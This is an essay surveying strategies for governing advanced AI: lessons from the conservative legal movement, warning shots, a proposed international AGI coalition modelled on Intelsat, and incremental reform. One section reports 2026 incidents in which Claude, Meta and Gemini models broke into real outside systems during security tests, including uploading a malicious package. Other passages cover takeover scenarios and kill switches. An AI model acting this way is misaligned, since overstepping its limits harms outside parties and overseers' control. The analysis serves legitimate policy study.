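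*The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, by Teles, examines how conservatives challenged liberal dominance of the American legal profession. They set up law firms to bring cases, built the Federalist Society into a national network of conservative lawyers, and established the economic analysis of law in universities. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) considers Teles's most important finding to be that legal change requires both demand from voters and a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges able and willing to carry it out.

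Tushnet's *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?* (2008) reports that Teles relied on interviews and on internal documents from conservative organisations. These sources are good evidence of what the organisers intended and how often they failed, but weaker evidence of how much the organisers changed the law, because Republican presidents were appointing conservative judges during the same years. Teles found no grand strategy behind the movement, whose leaders learned by trial and error. That supports paying for capable people more than it supports having them all work from one design.

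One part of the movement, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, could be properly tested. From 1976 to 1999, it gave an intensive economics course to almost half of all federal judges. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the district courts. They used freedom-of-information requests to find out who had attended, according to Farrell (2018) in *Law and Economics*. The course admitted judges in the order they applied and often had more applicants than places, so when a judge attended probably had little to do with that judge's opinions.

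Ash and colleagues found that, after the course, judges used more economic language and decided economic cases more conservatively. The judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured laxer enforcement of competition law, and imposed more or longer prison sentences. This is strong evidence that training can change how officials use their power.

Reformers should be careful about what they take from the course. A federal judge decides cases and holds the job for life, whereas a fellow in a ministry can only advise and may have left by the time a crisis comes. The course also weakened regulation, and nothing about the technique favours people who want more of it. AI companies can run seminars for officials too, and could probably spend more on them. GiveWell also worries that a funder may spend years strengthening groups that agree with it, only to find that they disagree by the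 time they have influence.

### When the shock comes and little changes

In 2022 Nate Soares, of MIRI, argued that waiting for a *warning shot*, an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe, was a poor strategy. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he treats the Covid pandemic as a trial run. Early in 2021, he had advised people worried about AI to try to improve governments' handling of biological risks. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares thought this much easier to restrict than AI, because few people profited from it, governments often paid for it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Yet he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He saw little reason to expect reformers who had failed at this after a pandemic to succeed with AI.

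Some replies to Soares raise good objections. One reader listed cases where governments acted strongly on a threat, sometimes before any harm occurred: fixing computers before the year 2000, tracking asteroids, and helping to secure the former Soviet Union's weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme. These cases count against Friedman's "only a crisis" claim as well as against Soares. A reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found officials easy to influence. Others pointed out that Congress was still considering money for pandemic preparedness, although a proposed $30 billion had dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill.

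Another reply was that Soares had reached his verdict too early, less than three years after the pandemic began. Campaigners outside AI often expect a major law to take six to ten years, and one foundation spent eight years and $100 million helping to win Medicare the right to negotiate drug prices. After Soares gave his verdict, an executive order of May 2025 required American agencies to suspend federally funded gain-of-function research that they considered dangerous, pending a new policy. This was some progress, though far short of the global ban he had in mind.

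Soares considered whether the reformers had simply been too junior. They had worked on pandemics for only a few years, and in another twenty they might be running departments. He had some sympathy with this explanation but doubted that sensible advisers had much effect. The study of the federal judges is a reason to doubt this a little less. But his comparison with virology still holds, because AI has much richer defenders and a prepared adviser would have to overcome them.

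A crisis can also produce a strong response of the wrong kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government took over airport security screening from private firms, a change that matched the failure fairly well. But Petridou and colleagues also cite research on how President Bush and Vice President Cheney used the same political climate to argue for invading Iraq. In an AI crisis, a government might start a crash programme to build stronger systems before its rivals do, and its advocates can prepare as thoroughly as anyone else. Reformers who want restraint need to make the case against a race before the shock. They might also write expiry dates into emergency powers, as MIRI's drafters did.

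*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* suggests that recognising a warning shot takes preparation. Its author became alarmed when ChatGPT appeared, and attributes this mostly to years of earlier thinking about which abilities would signal danger. People who hadn't done that thinking saw a clever chatbot. Earlier warning shots failed, on this account, partly because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. It would help if specialists in several countries agreed now on which events should cause alarm and what response each would justify.

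### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

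Reformers already had designs when the crisis came. MIRI had published its draft agreement the previous November, and Plan A came out in the same month as Anthropic's first disclosure. Neither the American nor the Chinese government took up either plan, and Trump spoke against global control at the UN less than two weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure. The measures that followed in the autumn were mostly voluntary or modest. The two governments agreed on their channel for AI incidents, and in November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

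The break-ins may have helped to bring these measures about, since both measures deal with incidents. But the timing alone can't establish that, and the two governments had other reasons to talk. The episode does show fairly clearly that published designs were not enough. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the policies were there, but the politics in Washington were unfavorable to any strong version of those policies.

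It was also a weak shock. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whose definition Petridou and colleagues use, expects an event that changes the agenda to be sudden and rare, and to become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. News of the break-ins came out over several weeks, much of it from the companies themselves, with an explanation that made each case sound like a faulty test. Petridou and colleagues describe the same pattern with extreme weather, which officials can treat as a run of isolated accidents and answer with a bureaucratic reorganisation. Similarly, the obvious response to a misconfigured test is to configure the next one better. The more worrying finding, that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real, takes longer to explain, and someone in government has to be able to explain it.

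Britain had such people, and its government testers reported a separate break-in themselves. A state with its own testers doesn't have to wait for a company to decide what to disclose. Prepared people will also have smaller opportunities to act. For example, minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the voluntary White House Accord, and reformers who already have a good draft can send it in now.

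## The case for letting a smaller AGI project grow into the authority

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might gain so much power that it governed the world without a treaty or anyone's agreement. The project's membership and voting rules would then matter as much as a constitution, so reformers who wanted a good global authority would have to shape the project before it succeeded. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published the piece as work in progress and has no current plans to take it further.

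### How a project could become a government

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can align an AGI with goals of their choosing.
2. The first project to build one has to choose those goals, probably in a written constitution. The obvious arrangement gives the project's board the final say wherever the constitution is unclear, and the right to change it. The board then controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
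3. An *intelligence explosion* follows, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
4. Nobody stops the project in time, and its lead becomes a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough to let it dominate the world completely.

The project could still hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. Forethought speculates that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other countries' forces without bloodshed and sabotage any rival project.

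Each step is open to challenge. MIRI's leaders reject the assumption about alignment, and if they are right, the board could not control its AI. The board also need not have the final say on everything, since a treaty could bar it from changing some rules.

The size of the lead is easier to check, and in late 2026 it was small. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within about a week OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which jointly led the index with Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's model ranked second to Anthropic's, with one of Google's close behind (Artificial Analysis,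 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Even the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six or seven months behind the closed models on cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These scores are for released models, so a company could have a larger lead in private.

A small lead could still become a large one. Suppose a project is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the next project reaches the same point, the leader will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, the leader will have made six months of progress, which its rivals could probably accept. So the argument depends much less on today's rankings than on how sharply research accelerates, how long that lasts and whether the leader can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought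 admits that nobody knows any of this.

The lead between countries is already wider than the lead between companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A project that pooled American chips would start much further ahead of its foreign rivals than Anthropic is of OpenAI.

Whether anyone could stop the leading project depends on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for making chips, until they got access to the models. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside.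 Forethought still prefers a coalition, because its members could restrain one another, even though outsiders would find it the hardest to check.

### MacAskill's coalition

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2026) describes what such a coalition might look like. Above all, he wants the project to have a monopoly on building AGI, at least briefly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it, and he wants no single country to be able to use the project to set up a dictatorship.

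Nine democracies would found the project. The United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Starting with a few countries should make agreement quicker. Other countries, including China, and the largest companies could join later by buying shares. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group because he thinks its absence would make China more likely to join.

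Members would give up training frontier models on their own. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), another version of the proposal, sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Members would need the project's permission to train above that limit, and inspectors would check that their models could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire AI companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over the last stages.

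Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so in practice the United States would decide them. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

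The draft treaty omits the founders' consent, and the omission could undo the arrangement. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than the two-thirds needed to make every major decision alone.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stayed below the training limit and did not attack its members. They would receive part of the project's profits, could buy access to some of its models, and would have the members' promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's practical reason for these offers is that a country that expects a foreign project to rule it might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

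All of this would be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought argues that people will design a much better government for that world after more thought and with help from AI.

MacAskill compares the coalition with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Drawbacks of the coalition |
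|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits the power of any one country; more legitimate; pooled resources may give a larger lead and more time to pause | More bureaucracy, and so more delay or incompetence; harder to keep secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, because a monopoly is more likely; perhaps better security | Power is easier to concentrate and abuse; less innovation |
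| A project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; a deadlocked Security Council could not stall it as easily | Weaker legitimacy; China is less likely to join, which raises the risk of a race or a war |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the coalition to all three. He worries that the arrangement would be unusual, make worse decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has also grown more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. A modest speed-up would leave rivals close behind the leader, so his change of mind also weakens the argument that the first project will govern the world.

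The White House has rejected much weaker arrangements than this one. MacAskill expects the project's chances to improve if American leaders come to believe in an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they will more likely see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity. So he offers the design partly as preparation, in case opinion changes suddenly.

### What happened at Intelsat

MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global satellite communications system. The United States could have built such a system alone in the early 1960s, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it did not. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, where a network imposed by Washington would have won little goodwill. The government also wanted to stop AT&T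 from building a private network for rich countries. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

They signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that began the process. Votes depended on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60 per cent of them. An American company, Comsat, managed the system. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed partners however many votes it had. The same rule would close the gap in MacAskill's draft. If members had not agreed after sixty days, the margin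 fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, so that the Europeans could not block them forever.

In return for these terms, Washington promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. The permanent terms, in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), reduced American control. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and Comsat lost its management contract after six years. A decision could also pass with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they held, so the United States could no longer block one alone.

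The interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent terms, but it remained in force until they were ready. They took effect late, on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share an important technology and later give up some of its control. But the United States gave up control of a commercial system in which its lead was shrinking. Its armed forces had their own satellites, and the permanent agreement exempted systems built solely for national security. An AGI project's lead might grow, and the same model could do both commercial and military work. Forethought concedes that if American dominance were increasing,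 Washington might refuse to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001 and left a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to supervise the company. ITSO (2025) writes that two cooperation agreements with the company lapsed after 2018 because the company lost interest, for reasons ITSO never learned. This is only ITSO's account, but a supervisor that neither owns nor runs the satellites has little to bargain with. An AGI project's board could be in the same position if a contractor trained and operated its models.

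### The fear of a universal despotism

The main objection to this route is that a half-finished authority may be the worst kind, because it would have great power before its permanent rules were written. A president, a contractor or a majority of the board might capture it, or its interim terms might never end.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against a single world power in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war, to one power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Kant wanted a league of independent states instead, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he described a congress that its members could dissolve at any time.

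A despot with superintelligence might never lose control, so there is less comfort in Kant's prediction that despotism eventually gives way to chaos. Human soldiers and officials can refuse orders or change sides, and they are harder to supervise at a distance. AI systems trained to obey could police a remote province as closely as the capital.

Supporters of a coalition reply that power may concentrate anyway. They argue that if an intelligence explosion gives the winner a decisive advantage, it is better for several governments to share it than for one leader to have it. In a deliberately simple model, Forethought assumes a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

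The multiplication is valid only if the leaders' characters are independent, but authoritarian movements often rise in several countries at once. Suppose that in one year out of ten each leader's chance is 80 per cent, and in the other nine it is about 13 per cent. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance of four such leaders at once is about 4 per cent, some 25 times higher than if their characters were independent. The value of *n* also depends on the voting rules and on who physically controls the computers, and under MacAskill's draft treaty it could be one.

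The reply also holds only if the explosion happens. If it doesn't, competing companies might have kept one another in check, and governments will have created the monopoly they feared. Forethought acknowledges that a government-led project might concentrate power more than a private one, because governments face fewer checks than companies. The case for the coalition is therefore strongest for people who think a large explosion is likely and trust the project's internal safeguards to replace competition as a check on power.

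### Whether the safeguards would still hold

MacAskill would divide physical control as well as votes. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and distribute the parts, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing, which can split a key into nine pieces so that any six are enough to rebuild it but five reveal nothing.

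These measures would make it hard for one country to seize the project before it had superintelligence. But somebody has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machines might then copy it. The kill switches would work only until the project had computers they could not reach, which a superintelligence could help it build in secret. MacAskill also suspects the United States would refuse the switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own share. The United States might accept that more easily, but it could then keep running its chips after its partners had destroyed theirs.

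The treaty would also restrict the AI's constitution, so that no model could be loyal to a single country or person. This safeguard has the best chance of surviving superintelligence, because a usurper would need the AI's help and the AI would refuse. But if the board can rewrite the constitution, a large enough vote could remove the rule. The founders could bar the board from changing it, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that an AI which rejected anything that would overthrow human rule would already have taken over. The founders would also need a way to check that the company training the model had not given it a hidden loyalty.

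An expiry date is only useful if something happens when it passes. Intelsat's interim terms continued for three years after their target, and MacAskill's draft sets no penalty for missing its own deadline. Five years after AGI may also be too late. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, whoever controls it will have little reason to make concessions at the conference. A proposal in Forethought's series would take effect earlier. When AI passed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement would work. The founders could also agree that the project would lose the right to run its most advanced models unless they voted to renew that right. That would give the partners some leverage while the switches and split keys still worked.

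The right to leave a project is useful only if a member has an alternative. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, as the Republic of China did in 1976, and a country that left could still send its calls by cable. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. If the Netherlands left an AGI project in its early years, it could take ASML's machines out of the supply chain, and the threat of this alone would give it influence. Once a superintelligence could design replacements for those machines, leaving would lose the Dutch their vote and gain them nothing.

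The promises to outsiders have the same weakness, since a country with no advanced AI could not punish the project for breaking them. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. If nobody could, the founders would have to settle the permanent terms and test the safeguards before building AGI, while the United States still needed its partners' chips.

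## The case for reform without a fixed end state

A training ban, a stock of proposals drafted for use in a crisis and a joint AGI project all require somebody to judge, years in advance, what institutions a world with advanced AI will need. Some reformers think nobody can make that judgment yet. They would strengthen existing institutions piece by piece, change course as they learn, and decide on a global authority only once they better understand what it would have to control. They need only believe that nobody knows the ideal end state, not that a known ideal would mislead people.

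### Von Neumann's objection to master plans

In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) argued that technology had outgrown national borders. He was a mathematician who had contributed to the atomic bomb and was serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission. Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, states and industries had coped with the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory. He argued that by 1955 they were running out of room, and that nuclear weapons worked too fast for any plausible defence.

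One response was to ban the most dangerous inventions. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints von Neumann's objections, the first of which is that harmful techniques are hard to separate from useful ones. Military secrecy attempts a similar separation, and von Neumann thought it succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would have to last much longer, and it would have to cover the whole world because any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. Only a near-perfect world authority could enforce it, and countries able to create such an authority would already have solved the problems it was meant to solve.

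This argument is too sweeping, though anyone who aims at an ideal authority has to answer it. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments limited production of ozone-destroying chemicals without settling their other quarrels. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) counts the agreement as a success. AI is a harder case, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others, while a government that feared a rival's AI would want something just as powerful.

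Von Neumann didn't trust a general resolve to abolish war, since the revulsion against war after the First World War had failed under pressure twenty years later. He thought the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He expected people to need new political forms but declined to describe them, because most first guesses about how a technology will change politics are wrong. His own guesses about technology support the point. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be altering the climate deliberately by then.

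Caleb Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applied the argument to AI in July 2026 in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He thinks history proved von Neumann right. Over the following decades, governments created the IAEA, the test-ban treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Watney admits that the results were uneven. Governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and at least twice, avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. Those escapes weaken the example, because people who study the record live in a world that survived and may credit the institutions for what was partly luck.

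### What nobody knows yet

The case for waiting is clearest with technical rules. Two or three years ago, according to Watney, AI safety researchers generally wanted companies to include alignment research in training data so that models would learn what people wanted. The emerging view is that companies should leave it out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law based on the earlier consensus might now be making models more dangerous.

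Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have become largely obsolete within months.

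MIRI's draft agreement addresses both examples by letting its technical body change the training limits. Negotiators could then agree on who makes the rules without knowing what the rules should be. To counter this, advocates of open-ended reform have to show that the right institution is uncertain too. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI will change what governments can do, so nobody can predict what kinds of governance will be possible afterwards. AI might automate tests and monitoring, for example, which could leave an inspectorate designed around human inspectors out of date soon after it opened.

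People also disagree about what a good outcome would be. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) offers advice meant to be useful despite this disagreement. Its method, called a "vector field", is like a map with arrows showing the direction of the wind. Each point on the map is a political outlook, and the arrow there shows how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policies that someone with that outlook supports.

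Superintelligence would create special circumstances in which people should reconsider how much weight they give to values such as economic equality. Their new weights would depend on both their current weights and the new circumstances. Working out these new weights is useful when it moves people who start with very different views in a similar direction. For example, a poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its income in foreign aid changes few lives, but an enormously rich state might be able to give everyone on earth an excellent life with the same share. Even people who care only slightly about foreigners would then have a strong reason to insist on it.

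Bostrom and colleagues want institutions to make decisions more quickly, understand the technology better and have laws that can adapt. They leave the end state open, but it could still include something like the ideal world authority. If only drastic measures could prevent a global catastrophe, they want somebody to be able to take those measures in time, perhaps by forming a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

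Directions are less helpful when they conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want AI progress to be both fast and safe, but they don't say how much speed to give up for safety. They also admit that their list of aims is incomplete. A reader complained in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* that they couldn't tell how much of what mattered was on the list.

### What they would do next year

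Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid restricting AI development for now but spend heavily on building the capacity to regulate it. They think recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so governments can't wait until the dangers are obvious. They would require developers to report on risks, help companies protect their models from theft, and protect employees who disclose a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law. The burden could be light, since they estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

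Governments would also hire more experts than their current rules require and keep the extra ones in reserve. MIRI's planners would probably welcome the reports, but they would hire people for specific jobs, such as tracking chips, and start negotiating limits on training. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI would be bad policy even if governments could adopt one.

The plan is "radical" in how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing could still be worth its cost, given what is at stake. This argument is reasonable if the worst outcome is wasted money, but a government could also abuse its new capacity. Because of this risk, they leave wider emergency powers off their list.

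Watney would build more organisations, including:

- a fully funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that assesses AI models, at about $84 million a year;
- an accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board;
- an observatory that spends heavily on computing power to find out, in controlled conditions, how far the strongest models can go in dangerous tasks;
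- a reserve of engineers with security clearances who can move quickly between AI companies and the government;
- more expert staff for Congress, partly to oversee how the executive branch uses AI.

Watney also suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting each pursue it differently, much as the defence research agency DARPA funds rival technical projects. He argues that this would help governments learn faster, since they may have only a few years for trial and error that used to take decades. The extra organisations would seem wasteful to someone who already knew which inspectorate the final agreement needed.

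Bostrom and colleagues suggest that governments work on existing global problems, partly for practice, and that international forums work through hypothetical ones. A successful fishing agreement, for example, would count as preparation if it taught officials how to cooperate. MIRI's planners would be more likely to have those officials carry out a trial inspection of a data centre.

Ball, who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would begin with American law and private regulators. A legislature would create a commission to license several regulators. AI companies could choose one, meet its safety standards and accept yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue a certified company for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a regulator's licence, every company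 it had certified would lose this protection. That risk should discourage companies from choosing the most lenient regulator.

Reformers who wanted one set of global limits would have little reason to support competing standards, and those who wanted a halt would not reward companies for continuing. The scheme also has a flaw that matters whichever end state reformers want. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that auditors have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them, and proposes compulsory insurance, so that insurers risk their own money. The threat of revoking licences, which Ball proposes, would partly address this, but revocation would punish careful companies along with careless ones, so a commission might hesitate to use it.

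Versions of the idea have made some progress. In 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme with up to five private verifiers, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. California's SB 813, which would have offered companies protection from lawsuits, failed.

Ball puts domestic law first because he sees no current path to global governance and doubts anyone could enforce global limits on AI without monitoring all its uses. Chatham House, the London think tank, also considers cooperation nearly impossible, and expects that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis. The evidence has become more mixed since Ball wrote. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. China and 28 other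 countries have also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Ball hopes other countries will one day adopt what works in America, but some of them may have their own rules by then.

### Ready for a crisis, with more than one plan

These reformers agree with much of the case for preparing for a crisis. Watney wants well-vetted ideas "on the shelf" before one arrives, along with legislative language and people who can explain the trade-offs. He points out that the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and DARPA within a year. Ball likewise expects brief opportunities for international cooperation, and thinks the United States is most likely to use them if it already has practices that work at home.

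MIRI would have one agreement ready for a crisis, while Watney wants a range of proposals, along with institutions that can tell which one fits. He cannot say whether the crisis will be a cyberattack, a misaligned model or a sudden Chinese advance, and each would call for a different response. Keeping several proposals up to date takes more work, and negotiators may find that none is as complete as MIRI's fifteen articles.

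Watney also wants support from both American parties, so that a new administration will revise institutions instead of abolishing them. Without that support, a government can lose the capacity to decide later even when nobody has shown that the capacity was useless. For example, the reporting rule that Winter and Bullock admire depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, and officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order.

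### Options that expire

The strongest objection to this approach is that keeping options open is itself a choice, because AI developers keep working while governments prepare. Winter and Bullock recommend only measures that hardly slow innovation. Their policy preserves a government's ability to regulate a dangerous system but not to prevent a company from building one.

Other options are also temporary. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can recall the copies. Control over the chip supply will no longer provide leverage over China once China can make its own advanced chips, which Ball considers inevitable. Dafoe warned that the willingness to share AI's wealth may not last.

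Sometimes keeping one option means losing another. Ball objects to the reporting devices that MIRI wants governments to develop for chips because the devices could create security holes, let the government spy on users, and give rivals another reason to make their own chips. Without the devices, inspectors may lack a reliable method when they need one, but governments that develop them may create a tool for surveillance and never sign the agreement that was supposed to justify it.

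The capacity to decide may also arrive too late. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within 12 to 24 months. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

Winter and Bullock reply that acting too early also closes options. They opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. They argue that Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have repealed the moratorium or replaced the state laws with federal ones. A strict federal rule could be just as hard to undo. They add that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want one lose nothing by supporting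 preparation in the meantime. Bullock (2026) accepts that such people will think the approach doesn't go far enough, but expects them to prefer it to the status quo.

This is a good argument for taking the early steps, but it leaves open when a government should stop preparing and act. Winter and Bullock say that regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever is in office. They do mention that *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, could help. For example, a legislature could decide now that large training runs will need permission once government testers find that a model can do most of an AI researcher's work. Reformers would then not have to win the whole argument during an emergency.

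Someone still has to choose the event and the response, and decide which expiring options are worth the effort to preserve. Protecting models from theft is an easy choice, since almost any future policy would benefit from it. Whether to put reporting devices on chips is harder to decide, because their value depends on whether governments will ever want an agreement that needs them. Reformers can make these choices without committing to one end state, but they need a short list of end states they might want.

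## Whether an unreachable ideal can guide reform

A short list of end states helps reformers only if an arrangement that nobody can reach yet can still help them decide what to do now. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, mostly in arguments about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worked out the principles of a perfectly just society before turning to the injustices of real ones. He called the first task ideal theory and the second nonideal theory, and thought that the second depended on the first. His critics reply that people can fight injustice well without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like.

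Most of these arguments also apply to AI. However, a just society is good in itself, whereas people want an ideal AI authority for the harms it would prevent, and another institution might prevent them just as well.

### Steps toward a target

Rawls thought that an ideal gives reformers a long-term aim, and A. John Simmons defended him in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) sets out the conditions that Simmons, following Rawls, places on each step toward the ideal. A step must be morally permissible, so it can't seriously harm anyone's legitimate interests. It must also be politically possible and likely to work. Reformers should generally deal with graver injustices first.

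Simmons requires each policy to be an effective part of a strategy for removing all injustices, so a policy that removes one injustice may still fail his test. Reformers may therefore have to choose a policy that is worse in the short term if the alternative would make the ideal permanently unreachable.

Suppose a government could either sign a voluntary safety code next month or spend two years counting AI chips, with little benefit until the end. The code would do more good at first. But if signing it would convince legislators that they had dealt with the problem, Simmons's argument supports counting chips.

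Making such a choice requires predicting how legislators will react, and Simmons accepts that philosophers need help from social scientists here. Hendrix thinks they also need a theory of power that explains why some injustices are so hard to remove. People may be holding on to inherited ideas, as John Stuart Mill thought, or economic interests may be shaping their beliefs, as Marx thought. Better evidence might change the minds of officials who doubt the dangers of AI out of habit, but if their doubts come from AI companies' heavy investment in persuading them, reformers may have to change what the companies stand to gain.

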